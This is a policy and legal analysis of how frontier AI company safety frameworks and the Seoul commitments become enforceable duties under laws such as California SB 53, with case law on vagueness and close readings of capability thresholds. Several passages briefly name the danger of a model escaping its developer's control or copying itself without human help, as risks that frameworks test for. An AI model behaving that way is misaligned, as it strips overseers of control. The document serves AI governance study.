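# Drafting problems in turning frontier AI safety pledges into enforceable legal duties

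## Company safety frameworks and the laws built on them

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company explains how it looks for severe dangers in its most capable models and what it will do if it finds them. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. The dangers include help with building a biological weapon, large cyberattacks, and a model that escapes its developer's control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the three best-known frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024, when no law required them to. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws based on such documents. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, describes these state laws. The European Union has its own rules.

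A company can promise "adequate" safeguards against a "meaningful" increase in danger in its own safety plan, because its staff will decide what those words mean. If the promise becomes a legal duty, a regulator or judge will need more precise wording to decide whether the company broke the law.

### The if-then form

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise that if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. The newsletter Transformer takes this formula from the policy analyst Holden Karnofsky. Part of the appeal, according to his Carnegie Endowment paper *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), is that people who disagree about whether major AI risks are close can still agree on what a company should do if a particular danger appears. For example, a sceptic who doubts that any model will ever help an amateur build a weapon gives up little by signing such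 a commitment.

A simple example of an if-then pledge comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. If a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, then the developer will tighten security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor its use in real time.

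The promise works in stages. The company first defines a capability threshold, the level of ability that would worry it. It then tests whether the model has that ability, using dangerous capability evaluations. If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards. These may include training the model to refuse certain requests, watching for misuse, and protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Many frameworks then call for a judgement about residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are working. Some refer to a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a given use.

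Company safety frameworks set their thresholds by what a model can do. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), a paper from the testing organisation Apollo Research, says the frameworks use capability as a proxy for risk, on the presumption that certain abilities are intolerably dangerous without protection. A company can test for an ability before release, while the harm depends on who gets hold of the model, what they want and what else they need. But the proxy is only as reliable as the description of the ability, and Pistillo reports that several researchers find the descriptions loose enough for reasonable observers to read them differently.

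### From Anthropic's policy to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023. The policy credits the approach to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. It is loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. The policy assigns models to AI Safety Levels, each with containment measures to keep the model itself secure and deployment measures governing its use. Anthropic placed chess programs at level 1 and Claude 2, its leading model at the time, at level 2.

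A model reached level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it had a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks that test whether a model could copy itself and keep going without human help. A court would find the percentage much easier to apply than the word "substantially". Anthropic also promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them. It left level 4 undefined but committed to writing the tests for it before first training a level 3 model, and admitted that the scheme involved "building the airplane while flying it".

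OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. It rated models low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards, in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. For CBRN threats, "high" meant that a model gave meaningfully improved assistance that would let anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, create a threat. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, keeps the conditional form, under which OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized".

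Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented it as preparation for risks beyond those of present-day models. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at first covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, 2024). All three companies have since rewritten their frameworks. In April 2026, for instance, Google DeepMind added to its notice of one revision (Google DeepMind, 2025) to announce a further kind of threshold.

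On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Britain and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai among the signatories. Its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more companies had joined by February 2025.

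In the central clause of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), companies commit to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A company may continue to develop and deploy a model only if it assesses that residual risk would stay below those thresholds. If no safeguard can keep the risk below them, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

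This was a large policy step, since sixteen competitors had accepted that there are models they should not build, but the drafting leaves a lot open. The text does not specify who does the "deeming", and it leaves the thresholds to the companies, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". It also gives no measure for "adequately". A definition at the end adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but does not name an assessor. The companies may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly. In the British government's press release, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the commitments but added that regulation would have to accompany them.

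The frameworks that followed differ most in what they require at the highest risk levels. Bengio and colleagues compare twelve of them. Meta's framework calls for the company to stop developing a model that reaches its critical level, and OpenAI's calls for a halt to further development until safeguards meet a set standard. At Microsoft, a high or critical rating leads to further review and mitigation. Nvidia's highest score requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee, such as the company's own AI ethics committee. A law that told each company to obey its own framework would therefore require Meta to stop development, but Nvidia only to assess the risks in detail and get a committee's approval.

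### How far their effect is known

In their survey, Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. They call the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies now use, but describe their effectiveness as uncertain. Outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies keep to them, because most of the documents are recent, public information is thin, and no standard external audit existed when the survey went to press. The frameworks seldom state an acceptable level of risk as a number, as the aviation and nuclear industries do, and they do not fully match international standards for risk management. The survey also cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

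There is also evidence that developers follow their if-then commitments, though it comes from the developers themselves. In 2025 several announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. This doesn't show whether the safeguards were strong enough, and Bengio and colleagues know of no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

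One outside tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and every other leading laboratory a C or worse, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Such grades depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so a low grade may reflect secrecy as much as carelessness.

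Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to assess in detail how the new legal requirements would change companies' practices or the risks themselves. Their survey covers evidence published before December 2025, and California's law came into force only in January 2026.

### Three ways for a law to use a framework

A legislature can require a company to publish its safety framework. The law may list topics the document must cover, but the company decides what to promise on each. This duty is easy to enforce because an official can check whether the document is on the company's website. But if the law requires only publication, a company that ignores its own framework faces no legal penalty, and pressure to follow it has to come from customers, journalists, investors and employees.

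A law can also require a company to follow its own framework, so that breaking any promise in it breaks the law. The legislature then does not have to decide which safeguards are right, which it may be poorly placed to do. But a company that promises more takes on more legal risk, so its lawyers will probably advise it to promise less.

The remaining design is an external standard, a requirement set by a legislature, regulator or standards body that applies regardless of what is in the company's own document. The EU's AI Act is the main example in force. It requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties are broad, and a separate Code of Practice supplies the detail. Companies may use the voluntary Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that do not sign it must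 show equivalent compliance in some other way (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

California's first and most demanding attempt, SB 1047, would have placed duties on model developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on what to do instead. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would disclose more and outsiders would have ways of checking what they disclose. SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed in September 2025. Its opening findings (AGORA, *California SB 53 September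 2025*, 2025) cite that advice and note that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, though not all of them reported enough.

The table sorts the main laws and drafts by their design. Nearly all of them also set some requirements directly, such as deadlines for reporting incidents. The external-standard column includes only rules about how safe a model or its safeguards must be.

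| Law or draft | Publish a framework | Follow it | Meet an external standard | Dates and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | Yes, including a full shutdown capability | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, under the Code; a summary can suffice | Yes, under the Code | Yes, in broad terms | Act in force since 2024; Code dates from July 2025 |
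| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | Governor signed it, September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | No | Governor signed it, December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes | No, but requires outside audits | Governor signed it, July 2026; takes effect January 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Yes | Yes | No, but would require outside audits | Pending in June 2026 |
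| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Yes | Yes | No | Pending in June 2026 |

Most of the classification draws on CSIS's comparison. The New York and Illinois starting dates come from "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026), and the other Illinois dates come from "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

These laws cover few companies. SB 53's framework duty applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's final text and the Massachusetts bill use the same test. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is a tenth as high, at 10^25 operations, and its AI Office can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

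In the United States, laws that turn existing company practice into a duty have passed, while the one bill in the table that went well beyond existing practice was vetoed. AEI defends that outcome, arguing that mandated transparency is the right place to start when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. CSIS describes the measures with the widest support as the minimum that everyone involved could accept, and doubts that they would be enough. Congress has passed no equivalent law, but CSIS reports that the state acts are already serving as models for a possible federal bill, so weaknesses in their wording may spread.

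### What an enforceable duty needs

Whichever design a legislature chooses, an enforceable duty needs four things: a fact that triggers it, required conduct that the company either carries out or fails to carry out, someone able to prove both, and a person or body with the power to act on that proof, such as by fining the company or ordering it to stop. These are the tests for every framework and statute discussed here, and failing one can be enough to defeat the duty. For example, a prosecutor can do little with a precise threshold without seeing the test results, and even full access to the results will not settle a case that depends on what "meaningfully" means.

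OpenAI's 2023 rule on weapons applied when a model received a "high" rating, which OpenAI defined. The rule required the company to hold the model back until safeguards lowered the rating to "medium." For proof, it relied on evaluations that OpenAI ran and a scorecard that its own staff kept. The company's leadership and board had the power to act, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group.

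Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, but the developer still writes the thresholds, chooses the safeguards and runs most of the tests.

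## How clear a legal duty must be for a court to enforce it

A company sued under an American safety law can attack the law's wording in two ways. It can argue that the law is so unclear that the Constitution bars its enforcement. It can also accept that the law is valid and argue that the government has not proved a violation, because nothing shows what a word like "adequate" required. Businesses have trouble winning the constitutional argument. The argument about proof is probably the greater threat to laws built on safety frameworks.

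### Vagueness and fair notice

The constitutional argument rests on due process, the guarantee that the government will not punish people or take their property without fair procedures. Under the vagueness doctrine, a court can strike down a law if people of ordinary intelligence cannot tell what it forbids, or if its wording lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. Under the closely related fair notice rule, the government may not penalise a company for conduct that the company had no reasonable way of knowing was unlawful. A court can cancel a penalty on that ground and leave the law in place.

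How much clarity the U.S. Constitution requires depends on the kind of law. The leading Supreme Court case is *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). A village in Illinois required a licence from any business selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Flipside, a shop that sold records, pipes, rolling papers and "roach clips" for holding marijuana cigarettes, sued before the village had fined it. An appeals court struck the ordinance down because it was unclear whether it covered some items, such as paper clips sold beside *Rolling Stone* magazine. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that, unless a law affects protected speech, a business challenging the whole law before it is enforced must show that the law is vague in all its applications. The Flipside could not show this because the ordinance plainly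 covered some of its stock.

The Court gave several reasons for tolerating more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law. Economic rules often cover a narrower subject. Companies have to plan, so a court can expect them to read the law before they act, and they may be able to ask the regulator what it means. Civil penalties are also less severe than criminal ones. A requirement that the defendant acted knowingly can make up for some imprecision, while a threat to free speech calls for a stricter test. *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, a law review article by Rice, calls these categorisations blunt. The ordinance was hard to classify because it carried only fines, of up to $500 a day, but the village conceded that it was "quasi-criminal".

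An agency can also clarify a vague law. The Village Attorney had written guidelines on which papers, pipes and clips needed a licence, and the Supreme Court read them together with the ordinance. It added that administrative rules will often be enough to clarify an uncertain standard, especially in economic regulation. The guidelines did not define "roach clip", but the Court found its meaning clear in the trade. A legislature could therefore leave "meaningful" assistance to a weapon-maker undefined in an AI statute if it gave an agency the power to define the term and the agency did so before seeking penalties.

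Two March 2026 rulings on California technology laws show how courts now decide whether a legal duty is clear enough to enforce. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which upheld an order blocking parts of a children's privacy law while the lawsuit continues. The law carried only civil penalties, of up to $7,500 per child. One clause barred businesses from using a child's data in ways they knew, or had reason to know, were "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. California pointed to clear examples, such as using the data to connect a child with an abuser. Smith answered that these were extreme cases and that the law gave no guidance on lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings. The "reason to know" wording did not make the clause clearer, because a company can know that a child is losing sleep without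 knowing whether the law counts that as material detriment.

A clause with some clear applications can still be open to challenge, despite *Hoffman Estates*. Smith quoted a later Supreme Court opinion that allows an attack on a whole law when "vagueness permeates the text". California also argued that family courts routinely apply another phrase in the law, the "best interests" of children. Smith replied that a family judge has detailed facts about one child, whereas a company would have to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its service. Frontier AI developers face a similar difficulty with "meaningful uplift", which means a meaningful increase in a person's ability to do harm, compared with what they could do with the tools they would otherwise have. Developers must judge this before release, for a large population of users they know little about.

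In the other case, a trial judge refused to block a law that requires AI developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a law blog post, reproduces much of the ruling. Judge Jesus Bernal thought the phrase less than clear by itself, but the statute follows it with a list of twelve topics. The developer xAI objected that the law did not define "dataset". Bernal replied that xAI used the word with ease in its complaint and had not alleged that it was ambiguous by industry standards. He also faulted the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

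A developer that wrote "severe" or "adequate" into its own framework would likewise struggle to persuade a judge that it could not understand the word. It could still object that officials were free to choose whichever meaning suited them. It might also ask for the stricter test that applies to speech, since a duty to publish a framework compels a company to speak. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj (2026) thinks the xAI suit is worth following because it previews such constitutional arguments. Bernal's ruling was preliminary, and *xAI v. Bonta*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports an appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

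### The order to run a "reasonable" security program

A law can satisfy the Constitution and still produce an order that no court will enforce. LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory. Someone installed LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on its billing manager's computer, which exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against "unfair" business practices, brought a case in 2013. It alleged that LabMD's practices, "taken together", failed to provide reasonable security, though it could have complained only about LimeWire. It eventually ordered the company to set up a comprehensive security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

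The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, threw out the order. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), Judge Gerald Tjoflat explained why by imagining a hearing to enforce it. The FTC tells a judge that LabMD's program lacks a measure, x, and so is not reasonably designed. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need x, and an equally qualified FTC expert disagrees. The order does not mention x and gives the judge no way to choose between the experts. To hold a company in contempt of court, a judge needs clear and convincing proof that it disobeyed, so the judge would have to rule against the FTC.

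If the judge sided with the FTC, the judge would in effect be adding a requirement to the order after the alleged violation. The FTC could then return to demand others, until the court was helping to manage LabMD's business. Each violation, or each day of a continuing one, could carry a penalty of up to $41,484, and Tjoflat wrote that imposing such sums under an imprecise order may deny due process. He thought a narrower order would have been easy to enforce, such as one telling LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs.

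The decision limits orders much more than statutes. The court assumed, without deciding, that careless data security can be an "unfair" practice, and it ruled only on the FTC's order to LabMD. The FTC could still write detailed rules or define "unfair" case by case. A legislature has to write for companies and events it cannot foresee, and courts can clarify its general words over time. An order follows a trial about one company's conduct, so the agency should be able to specify what has to change. The ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, although judges elsewhere may find it persuasive.

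Still, a state that wins a case against an AI developer will often want an order as well as a fine. By Tjoflat's reasoning, an order to "maintain adequate safeguards against biological misuse" would be too vague to enforce, while "do not offer this model to the public while its biology filter is switched off" would probably be specific enough.

### Rules, standards and management duties

The drafter of a statute has more freedom than the drafter of an order, but each way of using that freedom has a drawback. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a LawAI article by Winter and Bullock, uses an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. "Speed Limit 55" is a rule, and "drive safely" is a standard. The rule is easier to follow and enforce, but some people drive safely at 60 miles per hour and others dangerously at 50.

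*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between principles and rules for frontier AI. A principle is a very general standard, such as "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". A rule is more specific, such as a requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and make sense when a regulator does not yet know which behaviour would best achieve its aim. The choice is a matter of degree and can differ between requirements in the same law.

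Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and outside parties closely monitor how companies apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. The law would then probably become more rule-based over time. They assume that the risks are changing quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that regulators, who have limited expertise and information, are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They acknowledge that anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules from the start. The recommendation also depends heavily on close oversight, because without it a breach of such a flexible duty would be very hard to prove.

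A legislature can also require a company to run a process for finding and controlling risks, which scholars call management-based regulation. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to establish, document and maintain a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds this continuous process better suited to AI agents than a law that sets performance metrics, because agents' failures often appear only once they are in use. There is little enforcement experience because the EU has postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force," The National Law Review, July 2026).

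Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also want frontier AI law to often regulate a developer's procedures and activities, and to focus less narrowly on its models. Some dangers, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system, are unrelated to the properties of a particular model.

A company can complete every step that a management duty requires and still release a dangerous model. Legislators can try to prevent this by requiring an "appropriate" process, but then a court has to decide what "appropriate" means. The LabMD order had this problem because it required the company to run a security program with safeguards "appropriate" to its size and the sensitivity of its data, but gave no way to tell a good program from a bad one.

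The table shows one duty, protecting a model's weights from theft, drafted in each way. The wording is illustrative and does not come from any statute.

| Drafting choice | Sample duty | What the state must prove | How the duty can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Two senior employees must approve every copy of the weights | Someone made a copy without both approvals | Managers approve copies without checking, or thieves get in another way |
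| Standard | Take reasonable care to prevent theft of the weights | A careful developer would have done more | Experts disagree, and the court has few comparable companies to look at |
| Management duty | Assess the risk of theft every three months and fix any weakness recorded | The company skipped an assessment or left a recorded weakness alone | The company assesses the risk badly and records no weaknesses |

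### Precise rules that miss their purpose

A clear rule can fail to achieve its purpose even when everyone obeys it. Laws often regulate a proxy that is easy to identify instead of the thing legislators care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where the proxy does not serve the law's purpose because of careless drafting or changes in technology. The term comes from AI safety research, where a system can score well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they wanted.

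LawAI's examples include the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which let Americans copy music at home but required royalties on the sale of digital recording equipment. Congress expected digital audio tape to become the standard format and wrote long, detailed definitions around it. Those definitions left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied songs from a hard drive, the Ninth Circuit held that the Act did not apply. The judges recognised that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any manufacturer could avoid royalties by passing music through a computer, but the text was too clear to read any other way.

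The same could happen to a precise AI threshold. Anthropic's 50% threshold on its self-copying tasks protects the public only while success on those tasks reliably indicates danger. The amount of computing used in training, which triggers several current laws, has a similar weakness.

LawAI's suggested remedies include writing the law's purpose into its text, regularly reviewing whether the proxy still works, and letting agencies update it quickly. It admits there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. Quick updates also conflict with fair notice. A company that began training under one threshold could reasonably object to being penalized under a new threshold that an agency announced the week before release.

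### Whether vague terms are unenforceable

Courts can enforce legal duties that use words like "adequate" or "reasonable", although critics of framework-based laws sometimes argue that they cannot. Courts apply "reasonable care" every day in cases about car crashes and surgery. The main section of the Sherman Antitrust Act, which dates from 1890, simply declares contracts and combinations "in restraint of trade" illegal. In a footnote to *Hoffman Estates*, the Supreme Court distinguished an "imprecise but comprehensible" standard from no standard at all, and only the latter makes a law void in every application.

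A disagreement between two experts, like the one in LabMD, would not necessarily stop an ordinary negligence case. The jury needs only to find it more likely than not that the defendant was careless, so it can believe the more convincing expert. It would also have help from the sources that give "reasonable care" most of its practical meaning. In a case about surgery, for example, jurors hear what other surgeons do, the experts share a training and a literature, and judges can draw on many earlier decisions.

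Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and their safety frameworks are recent and rarely checked by outsiders. A court applying SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", would therefore have had little to compare a defendant with. Judges learned what careful driving requires from a very large number of accidents, but waiting for cases to accumulate is a poor plan when the harm is a catastrophe.

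Some of this material is starting to appear, since each new framework gives a court another company to compare. In the meantime, a court can still enforce vague terms against extreme conduct. A developer that promised "adequate" testing and ran no tests has broken its promise on any reading. Cases are harder when the developer ran some tests and its own experts call them adequate but the state's experts do not.

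### A checklist for framework terms

These questions apply to any important term in a safety framework, or in a law that relies on one:

1. Could the company's staff tell, before they train or release a model, whether the term applies?
2. Would two officials with the same evidence probably reach the same answer?
3. Is there a definition, a list of examples, an agency rule or a settled industry usage that gives the term content?
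4. If the term describes a process, what would count as carrying it out badly?
5. When qualified experts disagree, what could a judge use to choose between them?
6. Could a judge turn the term into an order that names what the company must do or stop doing?
7. Could a company satisfy the wording while the danger remains, and who has the power to update it?

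## Capability thresholds as legal triggers

A law built on safety frameworks usually imposes a duty once a model reaches a described level of ability. To enforce the duty, a state has to prove that a particular model fits the description. The May 2026 text of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a good test of whether a state could prove this, because OpenAI wrote it to satisfy regulators. It is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI keeps its older Preparedness Framework alongside it, partly for practices that go beyond legal requirements.

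OpenAI sorts abilities into three tiers for each of three dangers: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. A model at CBRN Tier 1 gives only a small advantage over public information. At Tier 2 it can help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. At Tier 3 it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or run the whole process of making a biological threat without human help.

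OpenAI writes that this system "quantifies" what models can do, but the only number in the CBRN tiers is the year 2021. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a review of company frameworks by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called OpenAI's earlier thresholds "primarily qualitative" and found no clear link between them and particular tests.

### What a state would have to prove at Tier 2

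A model reaches Tier 2 if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI compares this assistance with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". The state would have to prove that a model met each part of this test.

Researchers can measure counterfactual assistance by giving one group of novices the model and another only the baseline tools, then comparing the results. Whether the difference is "meaningful" is a matter of judgment unless somebody sets a number in advance. Anthropic did so for its own trials, where a doubling of participants' scores would count as a warning. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5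 by 1.97.

A judge could apply a threshold of 2 to those results, while experts could argue about whether either was "meaningful". But the trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 may be due to chance. A drafter who chooses a number should also specify how to treat statistical error.

The novice's background is easier to prove, because testers can record what each participant has studied. The term "novice" only needs a definition. OpenAI's 2023 framework gave an introductory undergraduate biology course as an example of the background, but the current version gives none. A student who has taken one course and a graduate with two years in a laboratory might get very different results from the same model.

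The 2021 baseline is definite and stays the same as AI improves, unlike a baseline of "current" tools. But it is hard to recreate because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. Testers would have to block those answers and accept an approximation of the older internet.

OpenAI also uses other baselines in the same table. Tier 1 covers models with a minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", with no date specified. A model could have little advantage over today's search engines but a large one over those of 2021, which would put it in both tiers. The examples overlap too. A Tier 1 model "troubleshoots common failure modes without prompting", while a Tier 2 model "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". A company's lawyers would argue for Tier 1. A rule that any model fitting two tiers belongs in the higher one could resolve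 the overlap.

Proving that novices could "create" a weapon requires the most expert judgment, because testers cannot responsibly let them try. Testers use written plans and harmless substitutes instead, and experts must judge how well success with these predicts success in making a real weapon.

The word "known" is simpler, and a drafter could attach a list of agents, though modified versions of those agents would be hard cases. The tier sets no minimum size for "threats", but a court might borrow one from the framework's general definition of severe harm, which mentions 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage.

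Even proving all of this might not establish a violation. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Under a duty to follow its own framework, the company could answer that it made this judgment in good faith. Reaching Tier 2 also does not require a fixed list of safeguards. OpenAI reviews the tiers when it decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, so a tier is more like evidence than a trigger. The Preparedness Framework is stricter on this point because it bars release at the equivalent level until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risk.

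### Tier 3 for cyberattacks

A model reaches the top cyber tier if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software maker) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

A test can settle whether an exploit works, but the other terms in OpenAI's threshold are much less certain. OpenAI does not say how many systems are "many", how well protected a "hardened" system is, or whether a web browser is as "critical" as a power station. The exploits must also be "of all severity levels". A literal reading would exclude a model that finds only the most severe flaws, which OpenAI surely did not intend.

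Anterola and colleagues mention TitanCA, a system of AI agents credited with finding 203 confirmed zero-day vulnerabilities in open-source software. Most people would call that "many", but finding a flaw is different from building an exploit for it, and much open-source software is neither hardened nor critical. Opposing experts could debate whether "many", "exploit", "hardened" and "critical" each apply.

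METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that tests AI models, uses more measurable wording. It includes a cyber tier for models that solve, with 50% reliability, certain hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A court would still need to know which challenges and which experts, but both sides could run the test. METR does not present the template as a recommendation. A model could also do well on such challenges without being able to attack a real power grid.

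OpenAI's wording for cyber Tier 2 shows how a small edit can make a case harder to prove. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reached the equivalent level if it removed "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The legal document adds that the model must do so in a way that provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". A state would now also have to prove that the uplift was substantial and that small organisations received it.

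### How one model can cross one company's line and not another's

The table compares Tier 2 with the nearest thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| | OpenAI, CBRN Tier 2 | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Google, CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
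| Who receives help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees | Actors with low to medium resources |
| How much help | "Meaningful" | "Significantly help" | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| What they can then do | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Create or obtain a chemical or biological weapon, and deploy it | Cause harm in Google's "reference scenarios" |
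| Compared with | Tools available in 2021 | No stated baseline | A world without generative AI |
| Minimum harm | None in the tier itself | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Severe |

A model might reliably guide biology graduates through making enough of a known toxin to kill a few dozen people, but give no useful help with spreading it. Such a model would probably reach OpenAI's Tier 2, but probably not Anthropic's threshold, which requires help with deployment and the potential for catastrophe. It would also fall short of Google's level for severe harm, though it might reach a lower level that Google added in April 2026 for attacks causing "significant but not severe harm".

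A similar case arose over cyber capability in April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber capability, announced safeguards and restricted some uses to trusted customers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a simulated network attack, but Anterola and colleagues note that it triggered nothing in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no cyber threshold. Anthropic may still have applied safeguards. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it explained that the scaling policy is voluntary and that it uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which has tiers for cyberattacks, as its legal document.

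Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons shows how a literal reading can cover more models than the drafter intended. The April 2026 version applied to models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that same month that, if this wording was taken "at face value", Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models already gave such help. Anthropic called this "a very literal reading" that missed the risks it had in mind, and judged that Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. A court enforcing the text might well have preferred the literal reading.

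Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May. A model now reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy a weapon when the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes give examples: "well-resourced" can mean millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, the "small number" is in the hundreds, and the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The new version is much easier to apply, although somebody still has to judge whether a model can replace such a specialist.

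The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has needed even more revision. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, because readers could take it either way. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools were greatly accelerating research but other factors kept overall progress steady. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

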